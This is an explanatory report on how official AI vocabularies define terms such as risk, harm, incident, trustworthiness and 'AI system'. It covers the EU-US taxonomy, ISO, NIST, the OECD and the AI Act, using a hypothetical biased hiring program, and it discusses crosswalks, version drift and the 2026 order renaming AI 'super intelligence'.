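An annex to the first edition lists 41 "pending" terms with no definitions. To avoid interfering, the experts set a term aside if a legislature or another institution was still defining it, or had already fixed a definition the experts could not change. In May 2023 the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and Commission officials could hardly publish a rival definition of "provider" while lawmakers were arguing over the official one. Many of the pending terms concern subjects the Act covers, including companies in the supply chain (such as importers and distributors), regulated uses (such as emotion recognition) and kinds of system (such as foundation models).

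The experts also left "risk", "harm" and "incident" undefined. Their caution was understandable, but it left a vocabulary for risk-based policy without a definition of risk. The missing definitions also weakened entries that the experts did write. For example, the definition of robustness refers to preventing unintentional harm, but two regulators who accept it may still disagree about whether humiliation or a lost job interview is a harm. Without a definition of "incident", the Roadmap's planned tracker had no agreed rule for whether to record a self-driving car's near miss.

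The measurement cluster defines "validation" as confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific use, but the annex also lists the word as pending, without explanation. The most likely reason is that the word has a second meaning in machine learning, where developers set aside "validation data" to compare versions of a model and adjust its settings. The draft AI Act defined validation data, training data and testing data, and the last two terms are also pending.

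The second edition did not resolve this ambiguity. Its new entry on loss functions, the formulas that score a model's errors during training, uses "validation" in the machine-learning sense when it mentions a "validation set of examples". Two engineers could therefore both report they had validated a program when one had confirmed it was fit for use in a hospital and the other had only tuned it.

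Four of the 13 new terms in the second edition correspond to pending ones: "AI system" (listed in the annex as "artificial intelligence"), the life cycle of an AI system, training data and deepfakes. The experts based the definitions of training data and deepfakes on the AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved in March 2024, and took the other two from the OECD. "Risk", "harm" and "incident" remained undefined. Unfinished legislation cannot fully explain this, because the approved Act also defined risk. The experts reviewed the pending terms but did not explain why they defined some and not others. "Generative artificial intelligence" also stayed pending, although the new definition of a prompt depends on it.

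### Can silence show consensus?

Nobody commented on 24 of the original 65 terms. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council experts considered this "evidence of an emerging consensus" about them on both sides of the Atlantic. (These are different from the 24 terms that they amended.)

A lack of comments on an entry is some evidence that commenters accepted it, since they had the whole list and would probably have complained about a seriously wrong definition. But the official call, as reposted in AmCham Norway's *Input on the First Edition of TTC WG1 EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy*, asked especially about the "completeness, relevance and correctness of the definitions", and people who answer a request like that mostly write about what they want changed. They would not comment on an entry if they found it acceptable or if they never read it.

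The 24 terms that received no comment could also have been missed by chance. Suppose each of the 34 contributions had discussed two of the 65 entries, picked at random. Each contribution would miss a given entry with probability 63/65, and all 34 would miss it with probability (63/65)³⁴, or about 0.35. On average, about 22 entries would then receive no comment, even if all 65 were equally disputable. Real commenters don't choose at random, and some probably discussed many more than two entries. Still, 24 is too close to 22 for the lack of comment to be good evidence of agreement.

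The experts also discarded comments about pending terms before they began their analysis, so the result does not reflect any dispute over "risk" or "harm". A better test of consensus would be to give European and American assessors the same cases and see whether they apply a definition in the same way. Agreement on "robustness" would be much more informative than agreement on "supervised learning", which would surprise nobody.

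### What happened to the list after 2024

The Council released the second edition at its sixth ministerial meeting, in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April 2024, according to the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024). Gaurav Pal, who runs the security company stackArmor, thought the second edition could lead to "one set of standards and compliance frameworks", as quoted in Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance*. Margrethe Vestager, then a vice-president of the European Commission, expected more tangible results from a new dialogue between the US AI Safety Institute and the EU's AI Office.

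The Leuven meeting was the last before the US election of November 2024. That month, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2024) described the Council's future as unclear and raised the question of whether results that Congress had not written into law would last. By February 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Trade Relations* (2025) described the Council in the past tense, as something officials had convened under President Biden. The AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025.

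Euronews (2026) called the Council obsolete in April 2026. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, told the broadcaster that Washington did not seem interested in a "formal structure" and preferred direct talks on specific issues. The same month, the Commission announced that it was discussing a new digital dialogue with Washington, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission and Washington to launch dialogue to strengthen cooperation*. In May, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) was still calling for the dialogue to be launched.

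Relations had worsened for reasons that had little to do with AI. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust*, identified the White House's attempt to annex Greenland as a turning point for European officials. The two sides still shared many aims in digital policy, but Scott called even those areas of cooperation "non-starters" for now.

There appears to be no third edition, and the working group has no evident successor, though the official web pages give little sign of this. In April 2026, the US Commerce Department still described the Council in the present tense on the International Trade Administration's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* page, and the European Commission's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* page still offered the second edition for download.

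Few uses of the list are documented. The clearest is in the *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy. In the glossary, published just before the list's second edition, NTIA wrote its own definition of AI accountability and described it as closest to the Council's. It also noted that a software industry association had endorsed the Council's entry. The Council's list also defined "trustworthy AI" and "red-teaming", in which testers look for a system's flaws by attacking it, but NTIA quoted NIST's framework for the first term and used a presidential order for the second.

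The list may have more influence than such citations suggest, but that influence is hard to detect because so much of the wording is borrowed. The accountability entry draws on an international technical specification, and NTIA noted that a NIST glossary from March 2023 has a substantially similar definition. A company that uses those words today may have taken them from the list, the specification or the glossary.

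## How do the main definitions of risk, harm and trustworthiness differ?

The EU-US experts left "risk", "harm" and "incident" undefined, but other bodies have published conflicting definitions of all three. An invented example shows how much the choice between them can matter. A supermarket chain in Spain buys a program to screen applications for store-manager jobs. In the first year, 200 qualified women and 200 qualified men apply. The program rejects 60 of the women (30%) and 20 of the men (10%). If it had rejected women at the men's rate, 40 more women would have got an interview. The chain no longer pays staff to read every application, and its yearly profit rises by €300,000.

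### Risk to objectives and risk of harm

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the guidelines known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is a deviation from the expected, and it can be good, bad or both. The chain's managers could therefore list the program's possible savings as a risk, next to the cost of a discrimination lawsuit. If they put the chance of losing such a case at 10% and the cost at €1 million, the expected cost is €100,000. That is well below the €300,000 gain, so the program looks attractive. ISO's definition covers both the gain and the loss, though ISO does not tell managers to subtract one from the other.

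ISO's definition of risk leaves open whose objectives count. ISO wrote its guidelines for managing risk "faced by organizations", which suggests that the chain's objectives count. If the chain aims to hire the best managers, rejecting good candidates works against that aim. If it aims only at profit, rejecting the women matters only because they might sue. The women are still "stakeholders", because ISO uses that word for anyone who can affect a decision, be affected by it, or believe that they are affected. An assessor may consider the women's objectives, but the definition does not require it.

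ISO may soon draw this distinction more clearly. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia lists a project, ISO 31011, which ISO registered in February 2026. Its draft scope distinguishes between risks organisations face, risks they cause, and risks to society, such as those to human rights.

The ISO definition of risk doesn't fit a steady, known disparity well, because it requires a deviation from what is expected. Once the chain knows that the program rejects 30% of qualified women, it expects the same result next year. On a strict reading, only the uncertain consequences, such as the lawsuit, are still risks.

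*Article 3* of the EU AI Act instead defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Under this definition, the chain's profit cannot offset any harm. The women's losses count whether or not they also hurt the chain, and a harm that is certain to happen has a probability of 1.

Both definitions of risk appear in ISO publications and in European ones. Guide 51, which ISO and IEC publish for people who write safety standards, defines risk in the same way as the Act. The core AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), uses the wording of ISO 31000. CEN approved that vocabulary as a European standard in June 2023, and standards bodies in 34 countries had to withdraw any national standards that conflicted with it. The Spanish chain can therefore find one definition of risk in EU law and a different one in a European standard.

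The definition of risk in NIST's 2023 framework falls between those in ISO 31000 and the Act. As reproduced in an Australian Government glossary of AI terms, it combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, which can be positive or negative. This resembles the Act's formula, but it counts the chain's savings as well as the women's losses. Because the definition starts from an event rather than somebody's objectives, an assessor can record what happens to the women without first showing that the chain cares about them. The framework lists possible harms to people, organisations and ecosystems, including discrimination against a group.

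Counting benefits helps because an assessment limited to harms could leave out facts that a decision should take into account, such as the tumours that a hospital's doctors would miss without a tumour-detection program. But benefits and harms often fall on different people. If the supermarket's assessor reported a single net figure, readers would not learn that the chain gains the money and the women lose the interviews.

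The definitions also differ in how much calculation they seem to require. ISO uses "likelihood" for the chance of something happening, whether expressed as a number or in general terms such as "unlikely". It avoided "probability" because English speakers often take that as a mathematical term, although some other languages have no separate word for likelihood. The Act does use "probability", but doesn't specify how to estimate it or combine it with severity. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* points out that the Act's definition implies a quantity, yet the Act also applies it to fundamental rights, which call for a qualitative judgement. In the supermarket's case, an assessor can calculate that a qualified woman's chance of rejection is 20 percentage points higher than a man's, but has no comparable unit for how bad it is to lose an interview because of one's sex.

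### What counts as harm

The AI Act defines risk in terms of "harm", which it does not define. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the subcommittee on AI, used this definition in a 2020 technical report. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page that compares the subcommittee's definitions, quotes it.

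Losing an interview is none of these, although long unemployment can damage someone's health. An assessor who used this definition of harm in the Act's formula would conclude that the supermarket's program carries almost no risk. The EU's lawmakers cannot have meant that, because they included employment among the areas where AI systems can count as high-risk, and their definition of a serious incident covers breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Harm under the Act must therefore include more than physical and material damage, but the Act does not specify how much more. For example, it is unclear whether an afternoon wasted on an application that nobody was going to read would count as harm.

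The 2020 technical report also borrows definitions that make sense in their original documents but work poorly together. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 took "safety" from Guide 51, as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, but took "risk" from ISO 31000. Safety then means the absence of intolerable effects of uncertainty on objectives, so an unexpected fall in the supermarket's profits could make its software "unsafe". SC 42 has since marked the report's entries for risk, harm and safety as early working definitions that are now deprecated. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a general information technology vocabulary also known as TS 5723, avoids the problem by defining safety without the word "risk", in terms that NIST's framework also uses.

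### Incidents, hazards and serious incidents

Risk concerns what may happen, while incident reports concern what has happened. The OECD calls an event an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or other harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
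- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could cause such harm but has not. A serious AI incident involves a death or a more severe form of one of the four harms. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes these definitions when explaining the EU's own reporting rules.

If the supermarket had discovered the disparity in a trial on old applications, it would have found a hazard. Once the program rejects real applicants in breach of equality law, there is an incident. The program does not need to have malfunctioned, because the OECD's definition also includes harm from a system's "use". It is less clear how many incidents there are, since the definition covers "an event, circumstance or series of events". One database might record the year's rejections as a single incident and another might record 40.

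The AI Act defines the narrower term "serious incident" and requires providers to report such incidents to a national regulator, normally within 15 days of learning about them. Providers are the companies that develop a high-risk system or sell it under their own name. For recruitment tools, the duty begins on 2 December 2027, according to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. Lawmakers postponed the duty in July 2026 but did not change the definitions of risk and serious incident, as the amending law's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

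A serious incident under the Act is an incident or malfunction that leads to one of four results, much like those on the OECD's list. Three include a threshold such as "serious harm", but the fourth, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, does not. The European Commission proposes to interpret the fourth as covering only breaches that interfere significantly with rights on a large scale, because regulators would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. One of its examples of a reportable breach is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their gender.

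The supermarket's program is a less extreme case. It rejects women more often without excluding them all, and 40 lost interviews may not be "large scale". But if the vendor has sold the program to 300 similar chains, about 12,000 women a year lose an interview. Each chain has records of only its own 40. The vendor has the duty to report, but it can add up the figures only if its customers share them.

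A vendor might also deny that any "incident" took place, since the Act doesn't define the word. The Commission's draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as documented. A program that learned from the chain's past hiring decisions may be working exactly as its developers intended. But the draft also gives "misclassifications" as an example of an incident or malfunction, and rejecting a qualified applicant is a misclassification. The draft's examples suggest that the Commission wants vendors to report such programs, but its general descriptions give the vendor an argument for not reporting.

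The draft treats an incident as the cause of a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have, but it does not specify whether to apply this test to individuals or to groups, which can give different results. Nobody can tell which 40 of the 60 rejected women would have got through at the men's rate. If 20 of the 60 would have failed anyway, each woman's chance of having lost an interview to the disparity is 40/60, or about 67%, which is enough for "probably". If the program had rejected 30 women instead, 10 would still have lost interviews to the disparity, but each rejected woman's chance of being among them would be only 10/30, or about 33%. In general, with a rejection rate of *w* for women and *m* for men, the chance is (*w* − *m*)/*w*, which exceeds one half only when *w* is more than twice *m*. Applied to individuals, the test would therefore miss any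 smaller disparity, however many people it affected, although it would detect that disparity if applied to the women as a group.

### Trustworthiness as meeting expectations

The European and American lists describe a trustworthy system by its properties, such as being lawful, safe and robust. ISO and IEC started from the people who deal with the system. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, their joint technical committee, an expert group within it gathered material on trustworthiness, called twice for contributions and condensed the common elements into one sentence. The version in the core AI vocabulary defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". TS 5723 uses almost the same wording.

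The program gives the supermarket the cheaper screening and competent managers it expects, but it doesn't give applicants the equal treatment they expect. The definition has no rule for resolving such conflicts, so an assessor who interviews only the supermarket could call the program trustworthy. "Expectations" can also mean either what people predict or what they are entitled to demand. In the first sense, the program would meet the expectations of women who have come to predict unfair treatment.

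The word "verifiable" also makes the definition stricter. If a vendor's program treats everyone equally but the vendor lets nobody check, the program is not trustworthy in the ISO/IEC sense. ISO/IEC TS 5723 adds that verifiability includes measurability and demonstration by objective evidence, which gives the people who develop metrics a central role.

The core AI vocabulary lists 12 characteristics of trustworthiness, including reliability, privacy and transparency. TS 5723 lists the same 12 plus accuracy, controllability and robustness. Neither list includes fairness, the characteristic on which the supermarket's program fails. The lists are only examples, and the core vocabulary discusses bias and fairness in its chapter on trustworthiness. But a company that used either list as a checklist could complete it without comparing how the program treats women and men.

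Someone assessing the supermarket's program would therefore write a different report under each definition:

| Definition | Does the program qualify? | Who gains or loses? | What the assessor would record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, ISO 31000 | Yes, as an opportunity and a threat | Usually the chain | Possible savings, the chance and cost of a lawsuit, and effects on the quality of new managers |
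| Risk, AI Act | Yes, if losing an interview is a harm | The women | Their extra 20-point chance of rejection, and a judgement of its severity |
| Risk, NIST | Yes | The chain and the women | The probability and size of each consequence, good or bad |
| Harm, Guide 51 | Only if someone's health suffers | The women | Probably nothing |
| AI incident, OECD | Yes, once a rejection violates someone's rights | The women | What happened, which right it violated, and the program's part in it |
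| Serious incident, AI Act | Probably, if the scale is large enough | The women | The number of women affected across all customers, the legal obligation and the causal link |
| Trustworthiness, ISO/IEC | It depends on whose expectations count | Any stakeholder | Each group's expectations, with evidence of whether the program meets them |

### One definition or several?

*The Language of Trustworthy AI*, a NIST glossary (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023), aims to make readers aware of the several meanings in use across computer science, statistics, psychology, law and other fields, rather than to declare one meaning for each term. A standards committee, by contrast, normally picks one definition for each term, because a requirement that a system "shall be robust" has to mean one thing.

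The glossary began as a database in early 2022 and had about 500 terms by that autumn. The search for each term's definitions started with standards, government reports and scholarly work, then moved to other sources such as news articles and dictionaries. Every definition has a citation. Each entry can hold up to five definitions, with further columns for legal definitions, synonyms, related terms and notes. The 2023 edition defined 511 terms, 218 of which had two or more definitions.

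That leaves 293 terms, more than half, with a single definition. A single definition does not show that the field agrees on a term, because the compilers may not have found or added others. When they could find no definition for a term, they sometimes used that of a similar one. NIST still offers the collection as a beta spreadsheet on its *Glossary* page and promises a final release later.

ISO's "one definition" rule applies only within a document, so the same term can be defined differently in another. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 found three definitions of bias in ISO/IEC texts on AI. The core vocabulary defines it as a systematic difference in treatment, which the supermarket can check by comparing 30% with 10%. An older text defines it as favouritism. A third, on software testing, defines it as the distance between a model's prediction and the desired fair prediction, so measuring it requires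 first deciding what the fair prediction would have been.

Even the two vocabularies that ISO and IEC published in July 2022 define robustness differently. The core AI vocabulary defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance "under any circumstances", which no tester could confirm. TS 5723 borrows this definition but replaces "any" with "a variety of". This makes robustness testable, but two laboratories can now choose different circumstances and both report that a system is robust.

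TS 5723 also shows a workable compromise between one definition and many. It keeps two definitions of reliability and labels each with its field, which helps readers choose. In cybersecurity, reliability means consistent intended behaviour and results. For systems, it means performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions.

Listing several definitions without labels can be worse than giving only one. The Australian Government's entry for risk contains NIST's definition, then ISO's, then the phrase "chance of harm", and credits all three to "NIST and ISO". A possible gain for the supermarket is a risk under the first two but not the third, and the entry has no guidance on which to use. A NIST-style collection would have preserved both senses of "traceability" that the EU-US experts had to choose between, and it suits a researcher who reads across several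 fields. But a buyer writing a contract needs to name one definition and its source.

### What crosswalks keep and lose

Someone who has to work with two definitions can link them in a crosswalk, pairing each entry with its closest counterpart and recording how well they match. Serious incidents should be an easy case, since the European Commission wants reporting under the AI Act to align with the OECD's framework wherever possible. Placed side by side, the two definitions give four rows:

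| OECD: serious AI incident | AI Act: serious incident | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or serious harm to the health of a person or group | Death, or serious harm to a person's health | Nearly equal |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Nearly equal |
| Serious violation of human rights, or serious breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | Breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | Overlap |
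| Serious harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm to property or the environment | The OECD's entry includes the Act's |

The row on rights is the relevant one for the supermarket. Only the OECD's definition covers a serious breach of American employment law, because the Act refers to EU law. Read literally, the Act also covers minor breaches of EU equality law, which the OECD's definition leaves out. If the Commission's narrow reading prevails, the Act would no longer cover minor breaches, and the OECD's definition would include nearly everything in the Act's. Guidance can therefore change the type of match without changing the wording of either definition, so someone has to keep the crosswalk up to date.

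Some rows in a crosswalk also need conditions. The Commission's draft maps significant incidents under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, onto serious incidents under the AI Act. A company must report an incident under NIS2 if it severely disrupted a service or could have. According to the draft, the same event is a serious incident under the Act only if the disruption actually happened, an AI system caused it, and it is irreversible. If a faulty AI program cuts off a city's electricity for six hours and engineers restore it without lasting damage, the company must report the outage under NIS2, but it is not a serious incident in this category of the Act. A crosswalk that only paired "significant incident" with "serious incident" would mislead the company's lawyers.

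The definitions of risk are even harder to translate, because how well they match depends on which objectives the assessor chooses. An ISO 31000 assessment can cover most of what the AI Act means by risk if the supermarket's objectives include avoiding harm to applicants. Otherwise, the only risk involving the women that the assessment covers may be that they will sue.

A crosswalk cannot supply information that nobody collected. A regulator who receives only the supermarket's net estimate, a gain of €200,000, cannot work out how many women lost interviews. But if the assessor has kept records of how many qualified women and men applied and how many the program rejected, the chain can use them for an assessment under any of the definitions.

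## Why do agreed AI terms keep changing?

A crosswalk between two definitions goes out of date when either one changes, and official definitions of an AI system have changed repeatedly since 2019. Some changes respond to new technology, while others are made because governments prefer different words.

### When the technology outgrows a definition

In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. Congress soon put nearly the same words into law, and they remain in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*. The wording suits a program that estimates whether a borrower will default, but it suits a chatbot less well. A program that drafts hospital discharge letters, for example, produces text, which is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. The definition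 is due for revision because an engineer would have to defend it by pointing out that the program works by predicting the next word.

The OECD's members revised their definition of an AI system in November 2023. They added "content" to the outputs and replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives", because a system can learn an objective that nobody wrote down. For example, a program that writes letters for a hospital might learn from the hospital's old letters to keep its own short. The EU's lawmakers then used most of the revised wording in the AI Act.

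| Definition of an AI system | Whose objectives? | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| OECD (2019) and US Code | Human-defined | Predictions, recommendations or decisions |
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | Human-defined | Content, forecasts, recommendations, decisions and the like |
| NIST (2023) | Any given set | Predictions, recommendations, decisions and the like |
| OECD (2023) and EU AI Act (2024) | Explicit or implicit | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions and the like |

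ISO and IEC published their core AI vocabulary in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT, and it did not define generative AI. Their AI subcommittee, SC 42, has since begun an amendment on generative AI and then a second amendment. An amendment changes or adds entries without replacing the whole standard, so readers have to consult several documents together. ISO and IEC normally allow only two separate amendments or corrections before they require a new edition, which limits how many documents a standard can be spread across.

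### How a changed definition affects other documents

Standards often cite a definition from another standard instead of repeating it. A dated reference, such as "ISO/IEC 22989:2022", points to one edition. An undated reference, such as "ISO/IEC 22989", points to the latest edition with any amendments.

Suppose a standard requires hospitals to keep an inventory of their AI systems, and an amendment to the core vocabulary widens "AI system" to include letter-writing programs. If the standard's reference to the vocabulary is undated, every hospital that follows the standard has to add such programs to its inventory, even though the standard itself hasn't changed. If the reference is dated, the inventories stay as they are, but they gradually stop matching those of hospitals that follow newer standards. Undated references suit a glossary for general readers, while a contract usually needs a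 dated one, because the parties should know what they are agreeing to.

Changing a definition can also change the statistics that depend on it. The OECD defines an AI incident partly in terms of an AI system, so a wider definition of the system also widens the definition of an incident. Suppose a database records 70 incidents in a year under the old definition, which excludes another 30 involving programs that generate text or images. If the database switches to the wider definition the next year, recorded incidents will rise from 70 to 100, or 43%, even if nothing else has changed.

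Statisticians can count one year under both definitions and multiply earlier totals by the ratio, 100/70, as they did to adjust France's old road-death figures. But this works only if generated content caused a similar share of incidents in those earlier years. It caused very few in 2019, so multiplying that year's total would add incidents that never happened. Recording the type of system involved in each incident is safer, because anyone can then recount old cases under a new definition.

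### The order to say "super intelligence"

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 29 September, requires federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", as far as the law permits. The order covers letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy documents and other texts that are not statutes. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term unless they are amended.

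The order gives super intelligence the same definition that the US Code already gives artificial intelligence. The newest official name for the technology therefore uses wording from 2019, which does not list "content" among the outputs. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and any changes to the statutory definition of AI. It is unclear whether he met the deadline. Any proposal would have no legal force until Congress passed it.

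The White House argued that "super intelligence" better captures the "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump had told the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" made it sound fake, and that a White House fact sheet added that the old name implies mere copying of human thought. The old name isn't especially accurate either. The computer scientist John McCarthy used it in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop, and many researchers have disliked it since.

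But the new name covers the same systems as the old one, so "super intelligence" in federal documents now includes both the most capable models and simple programs that recommend films. Renaming only the most capable models would have conveyed the progress the White House wanted to show, but officials would then have needed a test for which models qualify.

The procedure was also unusual for a technical term. Trump asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence". Stanciuc noted that the order cites no other consultation, although six technology executives, including the heads of Google and Anthropic, signed the document. By contrast, NIST spent 18 months working with more than 240 organisations on its 2023 framework.

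*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports two objections to the new term. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded with his own order keeping "artificial intelligence" in the state's documents. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would reserve the new term for models at or near the level of superintelligence.

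### Two meanings that already existed

"Superintelligence", usually one word, already meant a hypothetical intelligence that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. People often use it in this sense to discuss whether humans could keep control of such a system. In December 2026, for example, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence. A ban that used the order's definition would outlaw film recommendations. Lawmakers would presumably notice this, but less careful readers may not realise that a federal report on "SI risks" could be about errors in a program that sorts benefit claims.

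Dickey warned in *AI by any other name?* that organisations must now manage two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some settings but perhaps not in others. If a federal buyer asks whether a vendor's payroll software contains SI, for example, the vendor could truthfully answer "no" in the older sense of the term and "yes" in the order's sense. Wiley's lawyers pointed to a wider risk that federal usage will drift away from the international standards, state laws and compliance programs that refer to AI.

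Using "SI" for AI was ambiguous at NIST from the start, because the abbreviation has stood for the International System of Units, which includes the metre and the kilogram, since 1960. NIST publishes the American guides to that system. It now describes its work on evaluating AI as "SI metrology research", which a physicist would take to be about units, since metrology is the science of measurement. The page for NIST's AI centre lists "U.S. dominance of international SI standards" among its goals, which could be misread in the same way.

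The ambiguity matters most for the sense of traceability that the EU-US experts dropped, because laboratories call a measurement "SI-traceable" if its chain of comparisons leads back to one of the international units. Anyone who wants to use that sense in AI evaluation will have to specify which SI they mean.

### Uneven use of the new name

Agencies have mostly complied with the order, but many of their pages mix the two names. Giella found that the State Department introduced Pax Silica, its supply chain initiative, as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then wrote "AI" four times later on the same page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, yet half of the 12 projects it listed under its Office of Science had "AI" in their names. Some of these names are abbreviations, such as MAESTRO, whose M and A come from "Multi-agent AI".

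NIST has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) in some of the old text on its pages. It now writes that it announced two "super intelligence" evaluation programs in 2024, although one of them is called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI. It also counts its fingerprint tests of the late 1960s as "SI measurement". The same page still describes the US AI Safety Institute as new, although the institute was renamed in June 2025. A reader who searches for only "AI" or only "SI" will miss some passages, and a historian could easily conclude that officials spoke of super intelligence in 2024.

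### Removing topics and renaming institutes

Deleting a topic from a risk framework changes what people assess, while renaming AI leaves the framework's content intact. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. A notice above the online text of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) records the instruction. The revision was still pending when NIST (2026) briefed its advisory committee in March. NIST's draft of the replacement, version 2.0, is still open for comment.

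The White House presented the change as a defence of free speech and of objectivity in the AI the government buys. A reasonable argument for the change is that measuring misinformation requires somebody to decide which statements are false, and many people would not accept a federal agency's decision on disputed political questions. NIST's framework is voluntary, so it is of little use to companies or officials who regard it as partisan.

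Removing a term from a framework doesn't remove the harm it described. A medical chatbot that tells patients to stop taking insulin is spreading a falsehood, and identifying it requires no political judgment. An assessor might still catch this under "valid and reliable", but could also complete the assessment without looking for it.

Deleting diversity would also affect process metrics. The 2023 framework recommends that organisations prioritise workforce diversity and inclusion when they manage AI risks, partly because people with different backgrounds notice different problems. Critics of such policies doubt that they improve risk management. Evidence could help settle this, for example by comparing how many faults different teams find in the same system, but fewer organisations will collect it if the item is removed.

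Governments have also removed the word "safety" from the names of institutions. For example, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Announcing the change, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the change and saw it as continuing the institute's core mission under a new name, according to MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

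The group was right that much of the work continued, since the centre still tests models for dangerous capabilities. But NIST also gives it the task of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That role makes it harder for those governments to accept its definitions as neutral.

Related bodies changed their names too. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to emphasise crime and national security, but kept the abbreviation AISI. In May 2026, NIST changed the name of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which had brought together more than 280 organisations, to the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium (NIST, 2026).

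Governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which fits its work on evaluation methods. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI founded the network in November 2024, although CAISI did not take that name until seven months later.

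### Keeping a vocabulary usable

The simplest precaution is to keep a record of old names. NIST did this well when it added a note to an old press release explaining that the AI Safety Institute had become CAISI. The original text stayed accurate for its date, and readers could still find the successor. Replacing the old name throughout would have created the same kind of false history as the "super intelligence" programs of 2024.

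Version numbers show readers which text an author is referring to. In its 2023 framework, NIST said it would use a two-part number, in which the first digit changes only for major revisions, and keep a table recording the date and content of each change. The move from 1.0 to 2.0 therefore signals a major revision. A company comparing the two versions will need the table more than the number, because the number doesn't show whether NIST reworded, moved or deleted an item.

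**Stable identifiers** let people refer to an item even if its wording changes. They work best when they contain nothing that could go out of date. NIST used to put "AI" in the numbers of its AI publications, such as NIST AI 800-3 and NIST AI 800-4. According to NIST's news list, the newest draft from its AI centre is instead numbered SP 2400-801. The new numbers don't name the technology, so they could stay in use after another change of name, but people who cite the old series now have to learn which documents correspond.

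NIST's draft on adversarial machine learning also includes an index of attacks, so that other documents can refer to one kind of attack instead of the whole report. The index will stay useful only if later editions never give an old identifier to a different attack. CVE follows this rule for software flaws by marking withdrawn entries as rejected and not reusing their numbers.

The same rule would help users of NIST's risk framework. In version 1.0, GOVERN 3 covers workforce diversity and GOVERN 4 covers a culture that takes risk seriously. If NIST deleted GOVERN 3 and moved the later items up, every old reference to GOVERN 4 would lead to the wrong item. Leaving a gap in the numbering would look untidy but would keep those references correct.

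**Crosswalks** can connect old and new versions of the same terms, as well as different organisations' terms. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) links version 1.0 of NIST's framework to version 2026.1 of a catalogue of security and privacy controls. It states both version numbers and records whether each item is a subset of a control or only intersects with it. Users can see that the crosswalk does not yet cover version 2.0 of NIST's framework, and which matches are only partial.

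Some changes need more explanation in a crosswalk than others. For the renaming of AI, one line is enough for now: "SI" in a federal document means AI as the US Code defines it. That line could become wrong if Congress adopts a different definition. The OECD's revision needs more explanation because someone has to decide whether the old definition already included borderline systems, such as the hospital's letter writer. For a deleted topic, a crosswalk can only record that the new version has no counterpart. A buyer who still wants a vendor to assess misinformation can write version 1.0 or the topic itself into the contract, but cannot expect NIST to keep the old guidance up to date.

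## How is a quality such as fairness or robustness turned into a number?

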